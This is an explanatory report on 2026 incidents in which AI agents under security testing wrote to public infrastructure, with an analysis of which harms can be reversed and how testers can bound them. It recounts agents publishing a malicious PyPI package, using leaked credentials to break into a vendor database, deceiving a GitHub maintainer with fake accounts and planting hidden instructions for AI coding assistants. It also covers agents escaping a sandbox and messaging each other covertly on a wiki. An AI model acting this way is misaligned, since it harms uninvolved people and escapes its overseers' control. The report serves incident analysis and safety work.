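# Irreversible harm from AI agents under test that can write to public software infrastructure

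## Public registries and repositories, and why agents under test can reach them

In 2026, AI agents under test changed public computer systems outside their tests. One agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Another urged the volunteers who run an open-source project to accept malicious code, and agents from the developer OpenAI filled a German wiki with messages to one another. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

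An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works through many steps without a person directing each one. A test agent is an AI agent that its developer or an outside evaluator is testing. All three episodes involved shared public infrastructure, meaning the registries, code repositories, wikis and hosting platforms that many parties use and outsiders can write to. An artefact is anything an agent leaves there, such as a package, an account, a page or a message. Other people and machines may pick it up before the tester knows it exists. How much harm it can cause, and how much of that harm anyone can reverse, depends first on how these systems treat material from strangers.

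### Package registries

Programmers build most software from packages, which are components that other people have written. Installer programs fetch packages automatically from public stores called package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files that year. By late 2026, PyPI reported roughly 9.9 million releases, where a release is one version of one package.

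Almost anyone can add to that stock. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022) describes how this works on npm. A person opens an account and creates a package, which makes them its maintainer, and can then upload new versions at any time. npm stores the uploaded archive largely without regard to its content. Developers were publishing around 100,000 public versions a week at the time, and Sejfia and Schäfer considered it infeasible to review them all manually.

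An account is fairly easy to open. A new PyPI user must click a link in a confirmation email. PyPI (2025) treats that address as a strong sign of who owns the account and pairs it with two-factor authentication, a second proof at login. These checks show that someone controls a mailbox, but not who the user is or whether the user is a person. PyPI accepted any valid address except those from known disposable-mail services, as *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) explained after a spam campaign had opened over 250 accounts and published over 1,500 projects. PyPI has since improved its checks on the reputation of each address.

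Installing a package is mostly automatic. A user, or a company's build server, asks for one package. The installer finds the other packages it needs (its dependencies), fetches them and their own dependencies, unpacks everything, and sometimes runs code that a package's author supplied for the installation. A small component deep in the chain can therefore reach a very large number of machines. The package chalk, which colours text in terminal windows, had almost 89 million downloads a week when Sejfia and Schäfer wrote, and many of the people behind those downloads will never have asked for it by name.

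Code that runs during installation has ordinary uses, such as fetching a file that the package does not include, but it also lets a malicious package act before anyone has used it. npm's installer ran such scripts by default until July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the change in npm 12, which runs dependencies' install scripts only if the user has explicitly allowed them. GitHub, which runs npm, made the change because attackers were using the scripts to spread malware quickly.

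In Python, whether installing a package runs its author's code depends on the package's format. A wheel is already built, so the installer only puts it in place. A source distribution carries build instructions, and Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, points out that one older kind of build file executes automatically during installation. These differences affect only when a package's code first runs. In either language, the code runs once a program uses the package, with or without an install script. Older measurements of malicious npm packages come from a period when installing a package could also run its author's code, as it still does for some Python packages.

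### Scanners and mirrors

Registries publish packages before checking them, and outsiders do much of the checking. A scanner is an automated system that downloads new packages, and often installs them, to look for malware. Sejfia and Schäfer built one that examines a package in a few seconds and passes suspicious cases to a human auditor. In one week they ran it on 96,287 npm package versions and found 95 previously unknown malicious ones, about one in a thousand. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. In an account of two attacks on popular packages, PyPI (2026) explained that reports from a pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine.

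Scanners speed up removal, but they are also among the first to download new packages. They download even packages that no programmer wants, and a scanner that installs a package may run its code. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of the 15 outside systems that ran the test agent's package on PyPI was a security company's scanner.

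A mirror is someone else's copy of a registry. Companies run mirrors for speed and reliability, and to control what their machines install. Many mirrors are proxies with a cache. They fetch a package from the public registry the first time it is requested, store it, and use the stored copy for later requests. That copy may remain after the registry removes the package.

### Repositories, pull requests and wikis

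A code repository holds a project's source code and the history of its changes. GitHub is a platform that hosts repositories. Anyone can read and copy a public repository, but only its maintainers, often volunteers, can change the official version. An outsider who wants a change opens a pull request, a proposed edit that a maintainer reads, discusses and then merges or refuses. Registries lack this human check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in August in which a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code (*Incident Report*, 2026).

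The checkpoint protects little beyond the official code. A pull request is public as soon as someone opens it, and so are its comments and the account that opened it. Some projects also have automated systems that build and test a proposal before a human has looked at it. GitHub treats code from outside proposals as untrusted, and in June 2026 it changed a widely used default so that these systems no longer fetch that code in the settings attackers most often exploited.

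Openly editable wikis publish a visitor's changes without prior approval, and someone who dislikes a change reverses it later. This depends on people watching the site and on edits arriving at a human pace. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the wiki that OpenAI's agents used was a dormant site for German developers, where a single human moderator noticed the messages and began to delete them.

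### Reading and writing

An agent that downloads a package, copies a repository or views a wiki page is only reading, and it leaves an entry in a server's log and perhaps adds one to a download counter. Publishing a package, opening a pull request, editing a page and registering an account are writing, because they change what other people and machines encounter. If a test agent reads something harmful, the tester can usually deal with it by deleting the test environment, but this does not remove what the agent has written to systems the tester does not control.

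Most tests that need a network connection need it for reading, such as installing software, looking up documentation or fetching a tool. The connection also gives agents write access, partly because network rules commonly specify which sites an agent can reach, not what it can do there. A wiki serves its pages and its editing form from the same site, and GitHub provides code downloads and accepts pull requests on the same site. A rule that allows access to the site therefore allows both reading and writing, unless the tester adds a filter that inspects each request.

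An agent with a working connection but no password can still try to register an account, because shared public infrastructure gives accounts to newcomers. Agents did so on both PyPI and GitHub. Where the tester does supply a credential, it may permit more than the task requires. OpenAI gave agents in its research environment a shared login to an internal package service so that they could download software. The agents used that login to leave one another messages in the service, and at that stage they had exploited no vulnerability, according to OpenAI's technical report. Those early messages reached no outsider because the service was internal, but a credential for a public platform can also allow more than its intended use.

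The wiki episode shows that the problem also arises outside security testing. Willison describes the agents' task as some sort of web research benchmark, with supposedly controlled web access. The agents had to read websites to do the task, and they could also edit some of the sites they could reach.

### Why evaluators remove safeguards

The other episodes arose in tests of hacking ability, most of which are capture-the-flag tasks. The evaluator gives the agent a fictional scenario and hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine. The agent has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag. Anthropic says its own tests are open-ended and don't prescribe a method, since finding a way in is part of the skill being tested.

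These tests have become harder as models have improved. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and later added other benchmarks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes progressively harder evaluations since 2023, and the institute now also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through in many steps. Designers fill these environments with realistic detail because results from an obviously artificial network are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a real one. However, Anthropic notes that a realistic-looking target does not give a model clear evidence that it has left the simulation.

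Evaluators also switch off classifiers, the automated checks that developers usually release with a model to detect and block dangerous requests or actions. If a model fails a hacking task with the classifiers running, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a classifier stopped it. Developers need to know which, because they use the result to decide what safeguards the released model requires. AISI wants to know what the model could do for someone who misused it. Anthropic calls running without these safeguards standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI also runs them this way.

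Switching off the filters leaves the model's own training in place. Anthropic's models in the reported incidents still had their safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. OpenAI (2026) stated that, in its case, it had also reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. The filters would probably still have made a large difference. Anthropic later found that the classifiers of a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first disclosed. Anthropic holds that testing without filters is safe only inside adequate containment, which makes the network connection the deciding factor.

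Some evaluators also open that connection. AISI did so to let agents download tools and to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would have internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The case for open access is weaker than the case for disabling filters, because an evaluator cannot measure full capability through a filter but can supply many tools in advance or allow access only to selected sites. AISI already applied fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. A closed test loses some realism, and Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how much risk that realism justifies.

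### Three routes to public systems

In the reported cases, test agents reached public systems because the tester gave them access on purpose, someone left access open by mistake, or the agents broke out of their isolation.

In AISI's evaluation, where an agent opened the malicious pull request, the agents were given internet access on purpose. Their instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not. According to OpenAI (2026), one of whose models also took part, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. In the wiki case, OpenAI also intended the agents to have some access to the web, but not to write on it.

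The package reached PyPI because a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, had supplied the environment, and both it and Anthropic believed it was sealed. The model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The same kind of error at Irregular let an OpenAI model attack a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it partly revised that view and found the models' conduct at fault too, but maintained that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

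In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had limited the environment's network access to installing packages through an internal mirror. The agents found a previously unknown vulnerability in the mirror's software and exploited it to reach the internet.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that conflating these causes will lead to the wrong remedy, and the cases support this. A stronger sandbox (the sealed environment around an agent) would have made no difference at AISI, where no agent tried to break out. A simple test of the connection before the run could have exposed the fault at Irregular, but it would have found no fault at OpenAI, where direct internet access was closed. In both the AISI and OpenAI cases, however, the opening existed so that agents could download software.

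## Which harms can be undone

An agent's effects on outside systems often cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own those systems, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offered any way to roll an action back. On public infrastructure, how much of the harm can be repaired depends on how far it has spread.

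### From the write to the consequences

A malicious package causes harm in steps. An agent publishes it, other machines fetch it, and some of them execute it. The code then takes secrets or data, someone uses the secrets, and the harm spreads to other people. Wiki messages and pull requests involve fewer steps, since people or other agents read the text and act on it.

Publication is the easiest step to reverse. A registry's administrators can take down a package, a maintainer can close a pull request, and a wiki's users can restore an earlier version of a page from its history. This usually takes little work, but the platform or its volunteers have to do it, and the tester may have to ask them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

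Even a simple restoration can damage other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited the file. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

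Once other machines have fetched the artefact, the platform can stop serving the file but cannot delete the copies. Everyone who holds a copy must learn that it is harmful and then delete it. If nobody has run the code, deleting the copies is enough to undo the harm.

After malicious code has run on a computer, the owner can't be sure what is on it. In the GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in focal-manual-tests* (2022), GitHub told anyone who had installed that package to treat the computer as fully compromised. Deleting the package would not guarantee a clean machine, because an outsider might already have taken full control. The reliable fix is to wipe and rebuild the computer, at the owner's expense.

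Malicious code often looks for data or for credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems). The owner of a stolen credential can cancel it and issue a new one, after which the stolen copy no longer works. In *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, told npm users to find and replace the affected packages, and developers to revoke and replace any exposed credentials. Stolen data has no equivalent remedy, because a company cannot cancel an outsider's copy of its customer list.

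Revoking a credential prevents further access, but it does not undo what an intruder has already read, changed or deleted. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated, the model Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A company in that position cannot reverse the download, but if it has a backup, it can restore the records as they were when it made the backup.

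Whoever holds stolen material may also pass it on. Google describes a criminal group that sold stolen data or worked with extortion groups to profit from it. Once the material has been passed on, probably nobody has a full list of who holds it, so no single party can reverse the harm. If a test agent took the material, the tester may be the one holding it, and can delete it and tell the owners which credentials to replace. This helps only if the tester notices the theft and nobody else could reach the place where the agent stored the material.

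Along this chain, the work of repair shifts from the platform to people who never agreed to take part in a test. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that the effort needed to repair such harm depends on the action itself, however skilled the repairer. Even a better model cannot unsend a mistaken email and can only send a correction. Their proof follows directly from their definitions, so it clarifies the idea more than it tests it. It does support their advice to change the tools so that fewer actions are hard to undo, or to leave irreversible steps until late in a task.

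### Three classes of harm

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action is reversible if some sequence of later steps restores the initial state. Waghmare and Sufi set stricter conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
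- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. By that rule, nearly everything a test agent publishes to public infrastructure is irreversible. The rule is a sensible warning before the agent acts, but it does little to help the tester work out afterwards what people can still repair. For that purpose, testers should classify each consequence separately, since one package can cause several kinds of harm.

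A harm is **reversible** if the earlier state returns in full, nobody outside the test has relied on the changed state, and the repair takes no more than routine upkeep. For example, a bad edit to a wiki page is reversible if a moderator restores the page from its history before anyone has used the changed version.

A harm is **reversible at a cost to others** if people outside the test can reach an acceptable state again, but only through work or expense that the agent caused. For example, a company may have to replace its credentials, or maintainers may have to re-review code they had already accepted. The idea comes from database design, where engineers split a long operation into short steps and pair each with a compensating step. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) describes the compensating step as reversing the original "to the extent possible". Zhai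 and colleagues give the example of cancelling a booked ticket for a fee.

Zhai and colleagues judge whether a repaired state is acceptable by what the agent's user now wants, while Waghmare and Sufi leave that decision to the party whose authority the agent is using. Neither standard works when the agent harms strangers, who should decide for themselves whether the repair is good enough.

A harm is **irreversible** if no later action restores the earlier state or an acceptable substitute. Examples include an outsider reading private data, an agent deleting records that have no backup, and an agent deceiving a person. AISI notified the GitHub users its agent had interacted with. Such a notice can correct a false belief, but it cannot return the time someone spent on the deception or undo a decision they based on that belief.

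Whether a harm can be undone does not determine how severe it is, so a tester has to assess severity separately. A stranger who reads a pointless message on a wiki cannot unread it, but loses almost nothing. A large company can replace all its credentials, but the work may be expensive.

People also disagree about the classes. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 software tools on the pair's five-level scale and matched the scheme's draft labels on 75 of them. Most of the other 73 ratings were higher than the draft labels. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would observe a change and who could repair it, so a tester who classifies a harm should state both assumptions.

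### Removing an artefact and undoing its effects

Removal takes an artefact out of public view, while reversal returns the affected systems and people to their earlier condition. Removal amounts to reversal only if nobody has yet fetched, read or relied on the artefact. PyPI's security systems removed the test agent's package automatically, but this did not cancel the credentials the agent had obtained through it. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* points out that a compromised package can steal credentials the moment someone installs it. Removing the package quickly does not protect people who have already installed it.

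Removing a package does not reverse its effects, which are spread over machines whose owners may not know about them. The two are easily confused because removal is a single event that a platform can see and announce. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not detected the activity. Removal can also hide evidence. GitHub noted in 2022 that details of malware are hard to keep track of, partly because platforms typically take it down. It began publishing a notice after each removal so that people who had installed the package could find out.

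Restoring a backup often fully repairs damage to people's own files, which encourages them to assume, wrongly, that other harms can be undone the same way. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of anything an agent is about to overwrite or delete, so that no action inside the operator's own systems is truly irreversible. This guarantee does not cover sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions of this kind. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes an undo screen that marks the effects it cannot repair.

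A system can even look fully restored after losing data. In another experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent's tool created a database table and a later user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the later user's row.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent publishes a package that does nothing except occupy a name. The code harms nobody who installs it, but a developer who wanted the name must choose another or ask the registry to release it. This harm can be undone, though doing so takes other people's time. Part of it becomes irreversible if the developer launches under a different name, because users and documentation will then refer to that one. Removing the package may not return the name to the developer, because a stranger may take it if the registry lets anyone claim freed names. An administrator may do better to reserve it.

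The harm from a stolen key can also be undone if its owner revokes it before anyone uses it, but the owner has to issue a new key, update the programs that relied on the old one and search the logs for signs of use. The logs may be incomplete. After an attack on the npm package axios in 2026, SANS, a security training organisation, advised anyone exposed to assume that the attackers had keys the victim had not yet identified. Revoking a key to an online service makes it useless, but a key that decrypts files still works on any copies of those files the thief already has.

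A page is harder to classify if another agent read it before it was removed. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and artefacts, and later agents found and used them. Removing such a message does not affect agents that have already read it. But an agent's reading, unlike a person's, can be undone. Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's working context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. If the tester runs both agents, it can stop the one that read the page and discard that agent's context before the agent acts. If a stranger runs the reading agent, the tester may not know that the agent exists, and should count the reading as irreversible.

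Running malware in a disposable machine does no lasting harm if the machine holds nothing of value and cannot reach anything else, because the operator discards the machine afterwards anyway. In AISI's case, a member of the public opened suspicious code in an isolated environment like this. When the security company scanned the test agent's PyPI package, the agent obtained company credentials through the scanner, which Anthropic believes treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Discarding the machine could not have reversed that theft. A scanner's operator should therefore judge the possible harm by what the machine holds and can reach.

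### What it means to bound a harm

A tester can pay a company for the hours it spent replacing credentials, but cannot take back data that an outsider has read. The tester therefore has to bound irreversible harm before the run, which means limiting the worst such harm the agent could cause, whatever it does.

Limiting the loss from a bad outcome differs from making that outcome unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that a run causes irreversible harm, and *L* the size of the loss if it does. A bound is a limit *B*, fixed before the run, that *L* cannot exceed. It may leave *p* unchanged. Training a model to be more careful may lower *p*. Suppose better training cuts *p* from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Bad runs become rarer, but the worst of them is as bad as before, and a tester who carries out 5,000 independent runs still has a better than 99% chance of at least one bad run.

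Existing guidance treats preventing harm separately from limiting or repairing it. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes preventing an attack from constraining the damage and from restoring functions afterwards. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, tells organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront". It lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect the severity of harm, and the agent's autonomy among those that affect its likelihood. IMDA also prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. Telling an agent to leave real websites alone makes a harmful write less likely, but blocking uploads at the network prevents one as long as the block holds.

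Human review usually makes harm less likely but does not limit how severe it can be. A maintainer refused the malicious code from AISI's test, but the review would not have limited the damage if the maintainer had accepted the code. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. It now recommends limiting in advance how far an agent can act beyond its remit.

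A bound on the possible loss is reliable only if the barriers it depends on hold. Any bound that depended on OpenAI's internal package mirror would have failed when the agents escaped through it. A tester who sets a bound should therefore name the barriers that must hold and estimate how large the loss could be if one of them fails.

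## The malicious package an agent published on PyPI

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while the company was relying on an isolated test environment to keep the model away from real systems. Anthropic first described the case on 30 July 2026. After a longer investigation, it described the case again on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It has also released a transcript of what the model wrote and did. The two reports largely agree on the events, but the second gives a different account of who had installed the package and why the model had published it.

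### From the task to the package

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but Irregular had left the environment connected by mistake. The prompt did not list the systems in the exercise or limit where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic numbers the agent's actions from 0 to 1,881. Each action is one use of a tool, such as running a command, and the agent usually wrote some reasoning beforehand.

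| Action | What the agent did |
| --- | --- |
| About 30 | Reached the real internet, using credentials it had found inside the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI |
| 85–560 | Tried to get an account on PyPI, and briefly tried to get money |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which outside machines then installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected leaked credentials and used them on a real company |
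| 1,685–1,881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

The agent got the idea from a document in the exercise, which mentioned a Python package that someone at the fictional company regularly installed. It planned to publish a malicious package that this person's machine would install. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible. If they did, the agent took the expected approach but used the wrong registry, the public PyPI.

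The agent nearly recognised this early on. At action 81, when it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack if the registry was real, and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the concern. According to Anthropic's July report, the agent did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment, presumably because its training data ended earlier.

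The agent took more than 1,300 actions between the decision and the publication. Anthropic says each run in its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, someone reading the agent's reasoning would have had about seven hours to stop it, even in a 10-hour run. Anthropic lists live log monitoring among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

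When outside machines began to install the package, the agent assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise. At action 1,447 it described the scanning systems as part of a realistic simulation. It was still preparing the second package more than 400 actions later. The run ended because the session reached its time limit. Neither the agent nor anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had decided to stop it, and neither company yet knew that the environment was connected to the internet.

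### The 15 systems that installed it

The agent published three versions of the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic reported the time as "roughly one hour" in July and about 90 minutes in the first version of the September report, then a day later corrected it to less than an hour.

In July, Anthropic wrote that "15 real systems" had downloaded and run the package. It identified one as a security company's scanner and did not describe the other 14. In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors that had deliberately installed the new package in sandboxes to check it for malware.

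Anthropic states this as a belief and does not give evidence for each machine. It is plausible, because no established software depended on such a new package. One vendor may run several of the 15 machines, so fewer than 15 companies may have been involved.

If Anthropic is right, the package probably reached no ordinary user. That correction does not reduce the worst harm, which came through a scanner. One vendor's machine leaked its access credentials while installing the package, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's live database. The agent had not targeted this vendor and did not know the vendor existed when it published the package.

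This was a downstream compromise, meaning that the package harmed people or systems other than its intended target. The intended target was fictional, so all of the package's outside effects were downstream. A tester who checked only the systems named in the task would have found nothing at risk.

### What could be reversed

PyPI could reverse the act of publication, and it stopped new installations from the registry by removing the package. It could also close the agent's account.

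The 14 installations that leaked nothing were probably reversible too, provided that Anthropic is right that they ran in disposable sandboxes.

The vendor could reverse the leak with some work, but could not start until it knew about the leak. Anthropic has since notified all the affected parties.

The agent's entry into the database was the irreversible step. How much this matters depends on what the agent read, but Anthropic does not say in either report what the database held, how much the agent saw, or whether it changed anything.

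Anthropic holds the session record and can control who sees any private data in it, but does not say whether an outsider could have accessed the place where the agent collected the leaked credentials.

Faster removal might not have prevented the break-in. The agent began using the credentials about 60 actions after it started publishing. At the average pace of a run lasting 10 to 34 hours, that would take about 20 minutes to a little over an hour, so the removal and the break-in may have happened close together. To prevent the leak, PyPI would have had to remove the package before that one scanner installed it.

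The agent prepared a second package even though PyPI had removed the first. If the session had lasted longer, the agent might have published the second package and started the same sequence again.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic viewed its incidents as mainly operational failures because the prompt had given the model false information. Anthropic thought the model had believed this information, "arguably reasonably". Even then, Anthropic thought the model's behaviour was less than ideal, given how far it had gone to publish the package.

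In September, Anthropic described two faults in the model. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that its strong claims in July about what the model believed were based solely on what the model said it believed.

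Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the agent had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases. It attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and did not address the question for another 27%.

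This gap probably overstates the bias. The copies had not seen the prompt, which told the agent it had no internet access and so gave it some reason to doubt signs of a real network. A reasonable agent given that prompt would also have scored below 79%, though it is hard to see how it could have scored near 1%.

Anthropic's second test is less open to that objection because it kept the original prompt in place throughout. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Its answers became less accurate even though it had collected more evidence that the internet was real.

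The model's answers also contradicted one another. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%. When it had admitted that harm was possible, the same challenge led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or scale back its actions only 7% of the time. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

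These answers are imperfect evidence. Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the replies, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify them. Its attempts to read the model's internal activity provide even weaker evidence. One tool, which turns that activity into written descriptions, picked up signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the agent had explicitly called the environment simulated. Anthropic treats this result as only weakly suggestive because the tool can invent content.

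The case that the agent was reckless depends less on what the model believed. After reaching the real internet, the agent never systematically tested whether it was real. It looked for cryptocurrency, which is unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag task. Five times, it saw a sign that the internet was real and noted that its next step would work either way, although none of these steps was itself harmful. In replays of the run, stronger hints that the internet was real did not significantly change what the model did, and only an unambiguous statement made it abandon the real PyPI.

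Even in its revised judgement, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest. The agent did not try to hide what it had done, worked alone, and pursued no goal beyond the flag. Anthropic regards the conduct as a more severe form of faults it had already seen in its models.

Anthropic has found no single cause for the model's behaviour. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the behaviour.

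The two explanations are compatible. The misconfiguration explains how the agent could reach PyPI, and the faults in its conduct explain why it continued after recognising that publication might be a real attack. The July account was too generous to the model, mainly because it used the agent's stated reasons as evidence of what the agent believed. AISI's incident supports the harsher reading, since it also involved Mythos 5 and nobody had opened that internet connection by mistake.

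In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7's attack on a real company had done the most serious damage, but in September it was most concerned by the PyPI case because of how the model had behaved. The package may well have done less damage than the attack, but it is the stronger warning about what a similar agent might do with a package that ordinary programmers install.

### Accounts from outside Anthropic

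Irregular has published little about the package. On 30 July a spokesperson said that Irregular's own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular's longer account in August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributes most of the problems to its controls on internet access. It mainly concerns the fictional company whose name matched a real domain, and does not mention PyPI.

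Two of Irregular's statements also don't fit the package case well. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its incidents. Irregular says the trouble usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, which made it hard to spot, but the PyPI agent was on the real internet by about action 30. A check of its first few dozen actions could have shown that it was connected long before it published anything.

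Irregular says it has fixed the underlying issues, though CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gives few details. The headline's "human oversight" was the failure to notice that the company name was already in use, which does not explain how the package came to be published.

PyPI does not appear to have published its own account of the incident. In early December 2026, the front page of its blog had an incident report on download errors in August but nothing about the agent's package. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with the removal, while *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reports that a security expert in Vienna spotted the malware and warned of it. Both accounts may be right, because reports from people PyPI trusts can trigger its automatic quarantine.

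In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) also tried to identify the package, and matched it to one in PyPI's public records that was quarantined within 18 minutes of publication. The standard Python installer downloaded that package 19 times the same day. Hakan presents the match as correct but does not say who confirmed it, so these numbers cannot replace Anthropic's.

How long the run went unnoticed is also uncertain. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July, the day after it began reviewing its transcripts, but it does not date the run in either report. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the case under 30 July, but that is the day Anthropic disclosed it, so the date cannot be used to calculate the detection delay.

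An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, may settle some of this. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation and lighter, based solely on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the PyPI case by early December.

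## Agents writing to code repositories, wikis and hosting platforms

PyPI published the test agent's package before any person had looked at it. Other public systems rely more on people. On GitHub, a maintainer decides what enters a project, and on a wiki, volunteers reverse bad changes after they appear. In the summer of 2026, one test agent tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code, and others wrote to a wiki faster than its moderator could delete what they wrote. Agents also broke into Hugging Face, where the outcome depended on the platform itself.

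### The pull request in AISI's test

AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single long effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

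That agent worked for 34.5 hours, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, the security company Socket's account of AISI's technical report. It searched the public internet for words from the fictional scenario. Chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with AISI, and to a real program on GitHub. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would install the program's next release, and it expected to get into the network by adding its own code to that release.

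The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted a pull request that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It also sent the developers five file transfers under false names. Two carried malicious files, and the agent used the other three to urge the maintainer to accept and release the change. In a separate GitHub post, it left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

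Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was not a maintainer of the project, spotted the malicious code (Reuters, 2026). He was looking for open-source projects to contribute to after more than 20 failed internship applications. He posted a public warning on the project's page. The agent replied that its change was harmless, then opened a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his reading with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by the warning. A maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change for security reasons.

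Demir also ran the code in an isolated container on his own computer. Gooding reports that this briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but that the agent did not escape or obtain any credentials. Unlike the scanner that leaked its keys to the PyPI agent, the container evidently held nothing valuable.

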